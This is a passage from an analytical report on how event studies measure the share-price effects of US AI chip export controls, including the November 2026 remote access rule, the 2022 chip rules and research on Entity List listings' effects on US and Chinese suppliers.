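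This signal belongs in an estimate of what stricter US policy costs the industry, but not in an estimate of what one rule costs. The analyst can gauge its size by looking at companies just outside the rule's reach. The November rule required licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil. If shares in data-centre owners elsewhere that have Chinese tenants also fell, by more than their dependence on remote access by Chinese customers would explain, investors were probably expecting BIS to add countries to the list.

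### The run-up to the remote access rule

Investors had at least three months' warning of the rule. Reports of the review on 7 August made it seem more likely, but they also gave reasons for doubt. The Commerce Department had already shelved a draft rule on sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and it was unclear whether BIS, whose powers concern the movement of physical goods, could control the rental of computing power.

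Three weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* relayed a report that the administration was considering a rule aimed at remote access through Thailand and Singapore, and might show it to trade groups in September. By 12 November the Commerce Department was finalising the rule, according to two people familiar with the process cited in The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*.

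Morrison Foerster judged that the industry had generally anticipated some of the rule's provisions but not others. Besides covering remote access and the five countries, the rule gave foundries and chip-packaging firms fewer ways to show that a chip from an unapproved designer falls outside the controls. The price moves after publication therefore reflect a mix of surprises, and the remote access provision may have been one of the smaller ones.

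### November 2026, day by day

On Wednesday 11 November, AI shares were recovering from a sell-off the week before. *Asian shares mostly slip as Nvidia's troubles weigh on AI stocks* (Kageyama, 2026) reports that Nvidia gained 2.9% in regular trading, then lost 8.6% after hours on news that its board was meeting to discuss Jensen Huang. Huang had admitted to a relationship with a businesswoman whom unnamed US officials suspected of spying for China, an allegation Beijing denies.

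Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO on Thursday 12 November. Nvidia's shares fell more than 13% at the opening and were down about 5% later that morning (ABC News, *Nvidia stock tumbles after CEO Jensen Huang resigns*, 2026). Other chip companies' shares had at first risen on hopes of taking business from Nvidia (Lai, *Asian shares decline following stocks tumbled on Wall Street*, 2026). This pattern fits bad news about Nvidia rather than bad news about AI.

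The resignation was confounding news for Nvidia, but it was also news about policy, because Huang had opposed strict chip controls. When investors sold the Chinese developers Z.AI and MiniMax on Friday 13 November, they may have been pricing in a rule that BIS had not yet published. An analyst who discards Friday could lose part of the effect she wants to measure. If she keeps it, her estimate may include the effect of fears about controls that BIS never adopted. It is best to report the estimate with and without Friday.

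The rule came out on Monday 16 November. Asian shares were already mostly falling that day before anyone could read it, as ABC News' *Stocks decline in Asia as investor concerns over Nvidia fallout extend* (2026) shows. The Straits Times posted the Reuters story at 9:35 a.m. New York time, five minutes after US trading began. At 9:53, Associated Press' *More drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks drag the U.S. market* (2026) reported the S&P 500 down 0.7%. About an hour later it was down 1.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq 100 Leads U.S. Index Losses as Chip Shares Fall* (2026), and it closed down 1.9%.

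Most of the fall came after the story about the rule appeared, but Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026) lists several other possible causes. A survey of New York manufacturers had come in far below expectations, traders were nearly certain that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December, and Nvidia was to report its results the next day. Nvidia's board was reportedly not considering Huang's return, despite weekend reports that he had discussed returning.

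The pattern across companies suggests that the rule was not the main cause of the falls. The rule exempted American companies, so US hyperscalers had little to lose from it. Yet Alphabet fell 4.07% and Amazon 3.34%, according to *US moves to block China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Nvidia had much more to lose, but it fell 4.12%, less than half a percentage point more than their average. Intel and Micron each fell more than 6%. Investors seem to have been selling AI shares in general, and any effect of the rule on Nvidia is too small to see.

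In Asia, Tuesday 17 November was the first trading day after the news. International Business Times' *Trump's AI Chip Crackdown Hits Asian Stocks. Nvidia Partner Tumbles Nearly 10%* (2026) reports that MN Holdings and Critical Holdings, two Malaysian companies that build data-centre infrastructure, each fell nearly 20%. YTL Power lost nearly 10% and its parent company 8%.

Hong Kong's technology index lost only about 2%. International Business Times' *Hang Seng Falls 1.1% Below 23,500 as Hong Kong Tech Stocks Slump* (2026) names the rule as the main pressure, but also mentions Monday's fall on Wall Street, a strong dollar and weak Chinese economic data. Since the Nasdaq had fallen 2.5% overnight, a 2% fall in Hong Kong would not have been unusual even without the rule.

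These shares swung widely in US trading on Tuesday for no clear reason. AMD was up 1.6%, then down 4.7%, and finished 0.2% lower, according to Associated Press' *Wall Street shakes again as Nvidia and other jittery AI stocks swing* (2026). Nvidia fell as much as 3.7% before closing down 0.4%. After the close, it reported results that beat analysts' expectations.

By Wednesday 18 November, investors were also reacting to those results and to the news that Nvidia had stopped shipping its licensed Hopper chips to China. The rule did not require Nvidia to stop. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) treats the halt as a sign of the company's tougher stance after Huang's departure. The cost of the halt therefore doesn't belong in an estimate of the rule's effect, even though the halt also reduces China's supply of chips.

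Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said on an earnings call that day that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of its next models. Alibaba reported on Thursday 19 November that revenue from its AI cloud and computing services had grown 53% in a year, and warned that the rule might affect its plans for data centres abroad. It had also launched its Qwen4-Max model that week. These statements are good evidence about the rule, but the share price reactions to them are not, because investors heard about the rule, the revenue and the new model at almost the same time.

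Thursday was also the day the rule took effect, Trump was due to meet Xi and Anthropic's shares began trading. *Leitbörsen in Asien schließen mit Verlusten* (2026), from the Austrian news agency APA, quotes the analyst Jochen Stanzl as saying that Nvidia's results alone would have kept markets busy in a normal week.

In the two weeks to Friday, Z.AI lost 22% and MiniMax 34%, according to The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026). That period covers Huang's resignation, the rule, Nvidia's halt and an American proposal to make companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models. The falls are a reasonable rough measure of what the whole turn against Chinese AI cost these two companies, but they don't show how much of that loss the rule caused.

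### Which shares and hours can isolate the rule

| Shares and hours | Other news in the same hours | Can they isolate the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD, Monday 16 November | General AI sell-off, interest rates, talk of Huang's return | No |
| Nvidia, minutes around the release | Market opening, weekend news | Only with the exact release time |
| Malaysian data-centre companies, Tuesday 17 November | Monday's fall on Wall Street | Yes, for the largest falls |
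| Z.AI and MiniMax, Tuesday 17 November | Wall Street, Chinese data, Beijing's threat of countermeasures | Partly, if compared with other Hong Kong technology shares |
| Nvidia, from Wednesday 18 November | Results, halt to Hopper shipments | No |
| Alibaba, from Thursday 19 November | Results, new model, Trump–Xi meeting | No |
| Chinese chip suppliers, 30 November and 1 December | Expected growth in Huawei's chip output | No |

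The Malaysian companies have two advantages. They depend heavily on imported AI chips, and their exchange was closed when the news broke at about half past ten on Monday night in Kuala Lumpur. Suppose MN Holdings usually falls 2% for every 1% that the Nasdaq lost overnight. Monday's sell-off then accounts for a fall of 5%, which leaves an abnormal return of nearly −15%. Even if the company's daily noise is 4%, twice Nvidia's in a calm period, an abnormal return of −7.8% would be significant. The same calculation for YTL Power leaves about −5%, which could be noise.

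The late rally in Chinese chip shares has another possible explanation, which changing the event window can't rule out. Yicai Global cites market expectations that monthly production capacity for two of Huawei's Ascend chips could rise from tens of thousands to more than 100,000. Those expectations would lift the shares of Huawei's suppliers even if BIS had done nothing. The rule may have encouraged Huawei to expand, in which case part of the gain is an effect of US policy, but an event study starting two weeks after the announcement can't show how much.

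### October 2022

On Friday 7 October 2022, the day BIS announced its first performance-based chip rules, the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index of US-listed chip shares fell 6.1%. Investors had also received two other pieces of news within the previous day, so the rules may not have caused the whole drop.

After Thursday's close, AMD had warned that its quarterly revenue would be about $5.6 billion, below its forecast of $6.7 billion, because people were buying fewer personal computers. Before trading began on Friday, the US government reported that unemployment had fallen to 3.5%. Investors took this to mean that the Federal Reserve would keep raising interest rates, and the S&P 500 fell 2.8%.

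If the chip index has a beta of 1.5, the market explains 4.2 points of its fall, leaving an abnormal return of −1.9%. AMD's shares fell 13.9%, or 9.7 points more than the same beta predicts. If AMD made up 7% of the index, that excess fall accounts for another 0.7 points. That leaves −1.2% for the export rules and for whatever AMD's warning implied about other companies that sell computer chips.

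Monday 10 October is a cleaner test because investors had had a weekend to read the rules. The chip index fell another 3.5% and the S&P 500 about 0.7%, so the abnormal return was about −2.4%. Adding Friday brings the total to −4.3%, or −3.6% without AMD's contribution. If the index has daily noise of 1.5%, a two-day cumulative abnormal return has to reach −4.2% to be significant. Whether the reaction to the biggest chip control to date was significant therefore depends on whether one counts AMD's fall, which followed its warning about personal computers.

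Nvidia's 8% fall that Friday is a poor guide to how investors judged the October announcement. The company had disclosed on 31 August that it needed licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and its shares had fallen nearly 8% the next day. Equipment makers' shares are a better test, because the announcement put new limits on their sales and AMD's warning was less relevant to them.

Holidays make the reaction in Asia harder to interpret. China's mainland exchanges were closed for the whole previous week and reopened on Monday. A model that uses the previous day's US return would subtract Friday's 2.8% fall from Monday's Chinese returns. But the S&P 500 ended almost exactly where it began over the six US trading days that mainland investors missed, so they had hardly any US decline to catch up with. SMIC's Hong Kong shares, which traded during the previous week, are easier to use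 than its Shanghai shares.

Stock markets in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were closed on Monday for public holidays, so investors there first traded on the news on Tuesday 11 October. TSMC fell 8.3% that day. The S&P 500 had lost about 3.5% over Friday and Monday. If TSMC usually moves 1.2 times as much, the market explains 4.2 points, leaving about half the fall unexplained. A study with an event window of Friday and Monday would record no reaction from TSMC's shares in Taipei, although the new rules affected which Chinese customers it could serve. Using TSMC's New York shares, which traded on both days, avoids this problem.

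### Windows of minutes

The most direct remedy is to shorten the window until it contains only one piece of news. It also reduces noise. If Nvidia's daily noise is 2% and builds up evenly over the 390 minutes of a US trading day, noise over 30 minutes is:

2% × √(30 ÷ 390) = 0.55%

The smallest significant abnormal return is then 1.1%, compared with 3.9% for a full day. But noise doesn't build up evenly, because prices move most just after the opening, when investors trade on overnight news. If noise was twice as high as usual at 9:35 on 16 November, the threshold for that half hour was 2.2%.

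To use a short window, the analyst needs to know when the news reached investors. For the remote access rule, she has a news story posted at 9:35 and a Bureau of Industry and Security press release dated the day before. If some investors knew about the rule before the market opened, the day's first price already includes their reaction, mixed with the reaction to the weekend's news about Huang.

She also has to assume that investors understand the news within minutes. That is plausible for a short statement such as "Nvidia may sell the H200", but less so for a rule that changes remote access, country licensing and foundry checks together. Morrison Foerster published its summary for clients three days after BIS filed the rule. A window of minutes would mostly capture the reaction to headlines.

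### More and less exposed firms

Another remedy is to compare companies that a policy affects to different degrees. If other news moves them all equally, it drops out of the comparison. For each company:

return = common news + effect × exposure + noise

In an invented example, one Malaysian data-centre owner earns 60% of its rent from Chinese tenants and its shares fall 18%. Another earns 10% and its shares fall 8%. A 50-point difference in exposure goes with a 10-point difference in returns, or 0.2 points of return for each point of exposure. At that rate, Chinese tenants account for 12 points of the first owner's fall, and the shares of an owner with no Chinese tenants should have fallen 6%.

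That last 6% could come from the general sell-off in AI shares or from the new licensing delays, which affect every owner in Malaysia whoever its tenants are. The comparison removes both, so it measures the effect of losing Chinese tenants but understates the full cost of the rule.

The method assumes that exposure to the policy isn't related to exposure to other news, which is often false. Owners with Chinese tenants may be smaller and more indebted, so their shares would fall further in any sell-off. An analyst can check whether their shares also fell further than other owners' on earlier bad days for AI shares. This check doesn't help with news that affects companies through the same exposure as the policy. Huang's resignation and Nvidia's halt to Hopper shipments both hurt Chinese AI developers more than other companies, as the rule did, so the analyst can only use timing to separate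 their effects from the rule's.

### Placebo dates and control firms

A placebo test applies the same calculation to dates or companies that the policy couldn't have affected. If it finds effects there too, the original result is suspect. Cohn and colleagues recommend comparing the event day with every recent trading day. This is a good general check, but it assumes that the event day was otherwise ordinary, and neither 7 October 2022 nor 16 November 2026 was.

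A stricter test for the remote access rule would use as placebo dates only days when AI shares fell sharply and Washington announced nothing. With twelve such days, the event day can at best rank first out of thirteen, which would happen by chance 7.7% of the time. The analyst needs at least nineteen placebo dates for a first-place rank to reach the conventional 5% level. Such days are scarce, so she may have to go back several years to find enough.

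The same limit applies to control firms. An event study of the AI-agent news from early 2026 used seven. Even if the news had no effect, an affected company's stock would have a one in eight chance (12.5%) of falling further than all seven, so such a result can suggest that the news mattered but can't establish it.

With so few companies, one unrelated event can also distort the comparison. If one control firm drops 10% after poor results, the average for the seven control firms falls by 1.4 points, which makes the affected companies look 1.4 points better by comparison. Controls for AI news are especially hard to find because AI agents could change the business of almost any company that employs office workers. If the control firms also react to the news, the study underestimates its effect.

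### Pooling many events

When every announcement date has other news around it, researchers usually average the price reactions over many announcements. If unrelated news typically moves a share by 4% in an event window, it moves the average over sixteen separate events by only 4% ÷ √16, or 1%. This works when the other news is as likely to be good as bad.

AI policies often don't meet that condition, because governments announce them after events such as the release of Kimi K3 or the scandal at Nvidia. If the other news is usually bad for the same shares, averaging over more events won't remove its effect. Suppose it lowers returns by an average of one percentage point per event. The estimate will be one point too low with either sixteen events or a hundred, and the larger sample will make it look more precise.

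Pooling events is more convincing when there are many of them and most are routine, so that no crisis explains their dates. The performance-based chip rules of 2022 to 2026 are too few and too closely tied to politics for this. Additions to the Entity List are better suited, because BIS has made them on many dates and they name the companies they affect.

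## What export-control studies find across suppliers and Chinese firms

At least three event studies have pooled additions to the Entity List, and all three find that when BIS lists a Chinese company, its US suppliers lose 2% to 3% of their value on average. There is less evidence on Chinese firms. Investors appear to bid up the listed company's Chinese suppliers, which would make sense if they expect that company to buy more at home, but the timing of those gains is odd.

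### How much US suppliers lose

Allen (2021), in *Do Targeted Trade Sanctions Against Chinese Technology Companies Affect US Firms?*, studied the export-control listings of the telecommunications equipment makers ZTE and Huawei and of a group of Chinese AI and surveillance companies. Shares in their US suppliers lost 2.2% after adjusting for risk. Suppliers with stronger ties to the listed companies lost more, which supports attributing the losses to the listings rather than to a general fall in technology shares.

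BIS softened two of these listings with temporary general licences that let some trade continue. The Federal Register published ZTE's licence sixteen days after its listing and Huawei's one day after its listing. Investors who expected such exceptions had less reason to sell, so the 2.2% probably understates what a complete cut-off would have cost.

The largest of the three studies is *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised February 2025), the research behind the Liberty Street Economics post on export controls. It uses hand-collected data on Chinese additions to three BIS lists: the Entity List; the Military End User List, which restricts sales to firms with military customers or uses; and the milder Unverified List, for buyers whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. The lists contained 732 Chinese organisations, and a commercial database of supply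 relationships linked 92 of them to suppliers.

The final sample has 156 US suppliers and 250 events from 2010 to 2022. Each event is one supplier's reaction to one listing, so a supplier appears again if BIS later listed another of its customers or another subsidiary of the same customer. Crosignani and colleagues estimated each supplier's ordinary returns with the Fama–French three-factor model, using data from 150 to 50 trading days before the announcement. The average CAR from the announcement day to twenty days later was −2.5%, or −2.7% with a five-factor version of the model. Most of the fall came in the first few days, and the shares did not recover within the window.

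Individual reactions varied widely. The standard deviation of the three-factor CARs was 10.3%, and in a quarter of the events the supplier's shares had an abnormal gain of more than 2.4%. The average is informative only because there are 250 events, which would give it a standard error of about 0.65% if the events were independent.

The shares had also slipped before the announcement. Over the preceding ten days, the average CAR was −1.1% in the three-factor model and −0.7% in the five-factor model. Crosignani and colleagues see no evidence of an early reaction, and the five-factor figure is too small to distinguish from zero. But if the events are independent, the three-factor figure has a standard error of about 0.5%, which makes it just significant. The combined loss over the two periods is 3.6%.

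Leaks could explain the early fall, and so could event dates that are a few days late. In *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, a draft marked "very preliminary", Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) found that news reports came 1 to 13 days before a listing took effect, and they used the earliest report they could find as the announcement date. From five days before that date to five days after it, 111 US suppliers had an average CAR of −2.93%. Only 0.2 percentage points of that loss came before the announcement, so the early fall almost disappears when events are dated from the first news report.

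The estimates of 2.2%, 2.5% and 2.9% aren't independent, because all three studies include Huawei's listing in May 2019. The listing affected so many US suppliers on one date that any other news from that month has a large effect on the averages. On 10 May, less than a week before the listing, the United States raised its tariff on $200 billion of Chinese goods from 10% to 25%. A factor model removes a fall in the whole market, but not one limited to companies that sell to China. A comparison with US exporters whose Chinese customers BIS had not listed would control for this better. Crosignani and colleagues make that comparison for revenue but not for share prices.

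Liu and colleagues show that statistical significance can depend on whether a test accounts for news that affects many suppliers at once. For the eleven-day window, one standard test gives a t-statistic of −2.96, past the significance threshold of −1.96, but a version that allows for correlation between suppliers gives −1.80. An average correlation of only about 0.015 is enough to cause this difference. The result is stronger from the announcement day onwards, where the corrected statistic is −2.78.

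Some of the fall in suppliers' share prices may reflect risk rather than lost sales. *Navigating Geopolitical Risk* (Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, 2026) finds that mutual funds holding the affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns afterwards, and that fund managers responded by selling shares of exporters to China. If investors now demand a higher return for holding these exporters, their share prices fall even if they keep all their customers.

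### The $130 billion total

Crosignani and colleagues estimate that the average affected supplier lost $857 million in market value. They multiply this by the 156 suppliers to get $134 billion, which they round to $130 billion. Journalists and lobbyists can easily quote that figure as the price of export controls without explaining what it includes.

The total loss in suppliers' market value covers thirteen years of additions to three export-control lists rather than a single policy. It counts each of the 156 suppliers once, although they went through 250 events. Multiplying the average loss of $857 million by 250 instead would give $214 billion. The total also leaves out the fall in share prices before the announcement.

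Large suppliers could bias the total in the other direction. A 2.5% loss of $857 million implies an average market value of about $34 billion. If the calculation applies the average percentage fall to the average value, it is accurate only when large and small suppliers fall by similar percentages. Suppose a $100 billion supplier falls 1% and a $1 billion supplier falls 4%. Together they lose $1.04 billion, but applying their average fall of 2.5% to their average value of $50.5 billion gives a total of about $2.5 billion for the two, more than twice the true figure. Large suppliers tend to have more customers, so a smaller percentage fall would not be surprising.

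With a standard error of 0.65%, the 95% confidence interval for the average fall is 1.2% to 3.8%, so sampling error alone puts the 95% range for the total at about $65 billion to $200 billion. Allowing for correlation between suppliers would widen both ranges.

### What happened to the suppliers' business

US suppliers stopped selling to listed customers and also pulled back from other Chinese companies. Crosignani and colleagues measure this by comparing affected suppliers with US firms of similar size in the same industry that exported to China but had no listed customers. They follow both groups from three years before a listing to three years after.

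Affected suppliers ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed. They may have feared that those customers would resell goods to listed companies, which could make the supplier liable, or that BIS would list the customers next. Affected suppliers also formed 38% to 41% fewer new relationships in China, based on the paper's coefficients of −0.472 and −0.523 on a logarithmic scale (e^−0.472 is 0.62 and e^−0.523 is 0.59). The paper reports this decline as 60% to 68%, which seems to be an arithmetic error.

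The suppliers did not find replacement customers. Their total number of customers fell by about 13%, and neither their number of US customers nor the share of their customers from Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan or Australia rose significantly.

The suppliers' revenue fell 8.6% relative to the comparison firms, and their employment fell 6.6%. Operating profit relative to assets dropped by about a quarter of its usual level, though that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Investment did not change significantly. Banks cut term loans to the suppliers and charged them higher interest rates.

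The 8.6% fall in revenue is surprisingly large, because Chinese companies made up only 9.4% of the affected suppliers' customers on average. If those companies bought as much as the average customer, losing all of them would reduce revenue by about 9.4%. Chinese customers may have been larger than average, or the suppliers may have had other troubles that the comparison firms did not share.

The falls in profit and share price are compatible if investors expected the damage to be temporary. If a supplier worth 30 times its annual profit loses a quarter of that profit for three years, it loses 0.75 years of profit, or 2.5% of its value. If the loss were permanent, its shares should fall by about 25%. The 2.5% matches the observed fall in share price exactly only by luck, because the multiple of 30 is an illustration, but another reasonable multiple would not close the gap between 2.5% and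 25%.

The later losses are not fully independent confirmation that investors judged the listings correctly, because Crosignani and colleagues used share-price reactions to help choose which listings to study in these yearly regressions. BIS often lists a company and later adds more of its subsidiaries. In such cases, they kept the first listing only if it also produced the supplier's most negative CAR. The rule was meant to exclude first listings that covered only a minor subsidiary, and it removed 17 of the 156 cases.

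But share prices also fall for unrelated reasons. Suppose a supplier warns of weak phone sales in the same month that BIS first lists its customer. Its shares fall sharply, so the case stays in the sample. Weak phone sales then reduce its revenue over the following year, and the regression attributes that loss to the export control. Restoring the 17 excluded cases made the results noisier but didn't change them qualitatively, so the rule probably didn't create the finding, though it may have made it look more precise.

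### Where the listed companies turned

Chinese companies targeted by export controls replaced suppliers more successfully than their suppliers replaced customers. Crosignani and colleagues find that, after a listing, the targets ended 70% to 76% more relationships with US suppliers than comparable Chinese companies did and formed 49% to 60% more new relationships with Chinese suppliers. The targets' total number of suppliers did not change significantly.

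Targeted Chinese firms also seem to have bought more from suppliers outside the US. Among suppliers in allied countries that already sold to a target, revenue rose by 14% to 17% after the listing. For non-US suppliers in all regions, the increase was only 3% to 5% and at best marginally significant. ASML, for example, sold more lithography machines to Chinese targets for several years before the Dutch government restricted those exports.

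These numbers don't measure how good the replacements were. A new packaging supplier counts as much as a new chip supplier. The revenue figures cover everything the foreign suppliers sold, not only their sales to targets. The sample of targets is small, with 211 yearly observations of listed companies, compared with more than 270,000 for other Chinese firms.

American companies that sell a part to Huawei would lose from an export-control listing whether Huawei replaced the part with an equally good Chinese one or had to do without it. The share prices of Chinese firms that could make the replacement can help distinguish the two outcomes.

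### Gains at Chinese suppliers

Liu and colleagues looked for those firms in Chinese companies' disclosures of their five largest suppliers and customers. They found 62 publicly traded Chinese suppliers that had usable share prices and had sold to a target in the five years before the target's listing. Like the US estimates, the returns below come from the three-factor model. The p-value is the chance that noise alone would produce a result at least as large as the one observed, after allowing for correlation between firms.

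| Trading days around the announcement | Chinese suppliers' CAR | p-value | US suppliers' CAR | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | −0.56% | 0.97 | −1.03% | 0.05 |
| Days 0 to 1 | −0.09% | 0.95 | −2.02% | 0.02 |
| Days 0 to 2 | +1.06% | 0.40 | −2.69% | 0.01 |
| Days 0 to 5 | +2.25% | 0.14 | −2.70% | 0.01 |
| Days −2 to 2 | +2.26% | 0.02 | −2.34% | 0.03 |
| Days −5 to 5 | +3.48% | 0.05 | −2.93% | 0.07 |

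Over the eleven days, Chinese suppliers gained 3.48% while US suppliers lost 2.93%. Investors seem to have expected sales to shift from American companies to Chinese ones, which is how Liu and colleagues interpret the result.

The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. Nearly all of the US suppliers' losses came within three days of the news. Chinese suppliers gained nothing in the first two days, and no window that starts on the announcement day shows a significant gain. About a third of their eleven-day gain came before the announcement. A leak that raised Chinese suppliers' shares early should also have lowered US suppliers' shares, but those barely moved before the announcement.

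Investors may have needed a few days to work out which Chinese companies could replace American goods. That would explain the slow rise after the news but not the rise before it. Alternatively, BIS may tend to list companies when China's relations with Washington are deteriorating, and investors may buy Chinese suppliers at those times because they expect Beijing to promote self-reliance. The gain would then come from the broader technology conflict rather than from a particular listing. Comparing these suppliers with similar Chinese companies that sold nothing to the targets would help separate the effect of a listing from that of the broader conflict.

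A listing can bring existing Chinese suppliers new orders, but it also threatens the orders they already have. If Huawei makes fewer phones, it buys fewer Chinese screens. This threat is real, since *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) estimates that listing cuts a Chinese company's revenue by 58%. If the listings caused the 3.48% gain, investors expected the new orders to outweigh the lost ones.

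The suppliers' later results are mixed. In the January 2025 draft, their return on assets rose by 0.9 percentage points after a listing, but only after controlling for differences between firms. Total research spending did not change. The abstract reports more patent filings, but the draft's regressions show no significant rise in filings and a fall in most measures of patents granted.

A later conference poster by Liu and colleagues reverses that result, reporting that innovation at the Chinese suppliers improved, mostly at state-owned ones. The poster gives the same returns of +3.48% and −2.93%, but for a window of ten days either side of the announcement instead of five, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. Since the improvement was mostly at state-owned suppliers, investors may have been pricing in government support as well as orders from the targeted firms.

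Chinese companies don't gain from every kind of US pressure. Crippa, Kalyanpur and Newman (2025) studied the first Trump administration's actions against Tencent, which worked through investors and business partners rather than by withholding technology. Tencent lost value, and so did other Chinese companies and businesses connected to it, including some American ones. Restricting dealings with Tencent leaves no gap in the supply of parts for another Chinese company to fill. The difference between the two studies is therefore some evidence that substitution, rather than patriotic buying of Chinese shares in general, explains the gains after Entity List additions.

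### Chinese chip firms that are targets and substitutes

A US export control can be both good and bad news for the companies that matter most to AI. On 2 December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and added 140 companies to the Entity List, including Naura, a maker of chipmaking equipment, and Empyrean, a maker of chip-design software. Naura's shares fell 3.93% and Empyrean's fell 1.97% the next day, according to Caixin's *Chinese Chip Firms Play Down Impact of New U.S. Export Curbs* (2024).

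These are raw returns, and one-day falls of this size are common for such shares. If Naura's daily abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 3%, even one of −3.93% would not be statistically significant. China also banned exports of gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States that day, so investors had retaliation to consider too.

A small fall in Naura's shares could mean that the listing hardly mattered to the company, or that a large loss was partly offset by a large gain. The listing made it harder for Naura to buy American parts, while limits on foreign equipment gave Chinese chipmakers more reason to buy Naura's machines. If the first effect lowered Naura's value by 12% and the second raised it by 8%, the shares would fall 4%.

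Naura told the stock exchange that the listing would not materially affect its business. Naura had an incentive to reassure shareholders, but its prediction is plausible for the near term. An analyst cited by Caixin expected the targeted companies to see a manageable effect on revenue in 2025 but to have more difficulty developing their next products without American parts. Investors discount distant losses, so a control that slows China's progress in chipmaking equipment by several years might reduce Naura's share price only slightly.

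Cambricon, an AI chip designer, is another target that competes with the withheld American goods. Its shares rose in November 2026 amid fears of tighter US controls. By then it had been on the Entity List for years, so its share price already reflected that restriction, and a new control on Nvidia's chips mainly affected its competition. Being listed and seeing a rival restricted can therefore have opposite effects on the same company.

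SMIC's Entity List entry applies a presumption of denial only to items needed specifically for making chips at 10 nanometres or below. Other controlled goods still need a licence but don't face that presumption, according to Crosignani and colleagues. SMIC can therefore keep earning money from older kinds of chips even if the control prevents it from making advanced ones. Its share price reflects both businesses, but a US official assessing the control cares mainly about the advanced one.

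An analyst could separate these effects by comparing Chinese equipment makers that BIS listed with similar ones it didn't. Both groups gain from reduced American competition, but only the listed firms lose access to American parts. The difference in their abnormal returns estimates how much being listed lowers a firm's market value, provided investors don't expect BIS to list the others soon.

### Losses in Taiwan

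Export controls can also affect the share prices of firms in third countries. *The Impact of the Semiconductor Exports Bans to China* (Tsai and Wang, 2025) finds significantly negative abnormal returns in Taiwan's semiconductor industry when the US government announced sanctions on Chinese semiconductors. Companies that design chips lost more than those that manufacture, package or test them. Tsai and Wang attribute the designers' losses to fears that Chinese customers would place fewer orders.

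This seems to conflict with the higher revenue that Crosignani and colleagues found at non-US suppliers in allied countries, including Taiwan. The reach of the control may explain the difference. A non-US supplier gains when a US control stops only its American competitors from selling to a target. It loses when the control covers its own products, as BIS's 2020 rule did for foreign foundries making Huawei's chips with US technology. It also loses if a Chinese customer that can't get one American component cancels its orders for the device's other parts.

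Foundries' shares may have fallen less than designers' shares because foundries can use the same production lines for a customer in another country. A chip that a Taiwanese designer developed for one Chinese phone maker is harder to sell to someone else.

In an event study, the analyst therefore has to sort third-country suppliers by whether the rule still allows them to sell to the target, rather than count them all as winners or all as losers.

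### How well the results apply to AI chips

The stock sample in *Securing Technological Leadership?* ends in 2022, the year BIS introduced its first performance-based chip rules. It covers companies that BIS added to lists by name, most of them in telecommunications, transport and electronic equipment. An estimate of what those listings cost suppliers, however accurate, would not measure what the chip rules cost Nvidia.

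A performance rule causes a larger loss for a given product than a listing does, because it takes away every customer in the country instead of one. After Huawei's listing, an American supplier could still sell parts to Huawei's Chinese competitors, and might recover some revenue if those competitors took over Huawei's sales. Nvidia couldn't recover revenue this way with a chip that no Chinese company may buy without a licence.

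During a chip shortage, Nvidia can sell other customers much of what it can't send to China. Most of the suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied weren't turning other customers away, so when they lost a Chinese buyer, they lost the sale. Their failure to replace Chinese customers is therefore a poor guide to how export controls affect Nvidia during a shortage.

The average would be an unreliable predictor for any single company even if the policies were identical, because the standard deviation between events was 10.3%. A 2.5% fall in Nvidia's value in April 2025 would have been $69 billion, not far below the $80 billion estimated earlier for the H20 restriction, but such a prediction could easily have been wrong by several times that amount.

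BIS also paused additions to the Entity List for about a year. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) found that there had been none since October 2025, and warned that without new entries the list fails to cover buyers as they switch to new intermediaries. Existing entries still mattered, since six of the seven export enforcement actions in 2026 up to that point involved Entity List violations. BIS resumed additions in November 2026 with Megaspeed and six other firms. After the pause, investors may have found these listings more surprising than the ones in the older studies.

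The older results are most useful for AI-related controls that resemble the earlier ones, such as a listing that stops several American companies from selling ordinary components or software to a Chinese server maker. For a rule on AI chips, they offer a method and some reasonable guesses about the direction of the effect, but not a usable estimate of its size.

### Compliance, denial and substitution

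The evidence that US companies comply is clearer than the evidence on the other two questions. Investors sold suppliers' shares when BIS listed their customers, which they would have had little reason to do if they expected business to continue. The suppliers then ended those relationships and avoided other Chinese customers too. Some goods can still reach a listed company through intermediaries that the supplier doesn't know about, and a database of known relationships would miss those sales. But suppliers' revenue fell, and widespread evasion should have protected it.

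Even when American companies comply, export controls may not deny a target the parts it needs, because it may find an equally good Chinese or Dutch supplier. The share prices in these studies don't show whether a target found such a supplier or had to make worse products. Albertson and colleagues' estimate of a 58% fall in revenue suggests that the targets were harmed, but revenue could have fallen because they lost foreign customers or because they lacked parts.

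The cost to suppliers doesn't count against denial either. Macchiavelli, who helped produce the $130 billion estimate, has argued that the controls hurt American companies' profits. His opponent in CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States' Lead—Or Protect It?* accepts that the controls cost sales but replies that what matters is how American companies stand relative to their competitors. On this view, the worst outcome is for foreign firms to fill the gap, because China then gets the technology anyway and may later compete with American companies in other markets. The higher revenue at suppliers in allied countries is evidence that foreign firms filled some of the gap.

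Targeted firms formed more relationships with Chinese suppliers, and the shares of such suppliers rose around the time of the listings. Both findings suggest substitution, but the relationships are the better evidence because the share-price gains are statistically fragile and partly came too early. Even a statistically solid gain would not show how good the Chinese replacements would become, because the table of expected signs has US suppliers' shares falling and Chinese suppliers' shares rising under denial both with and without faster substitution.

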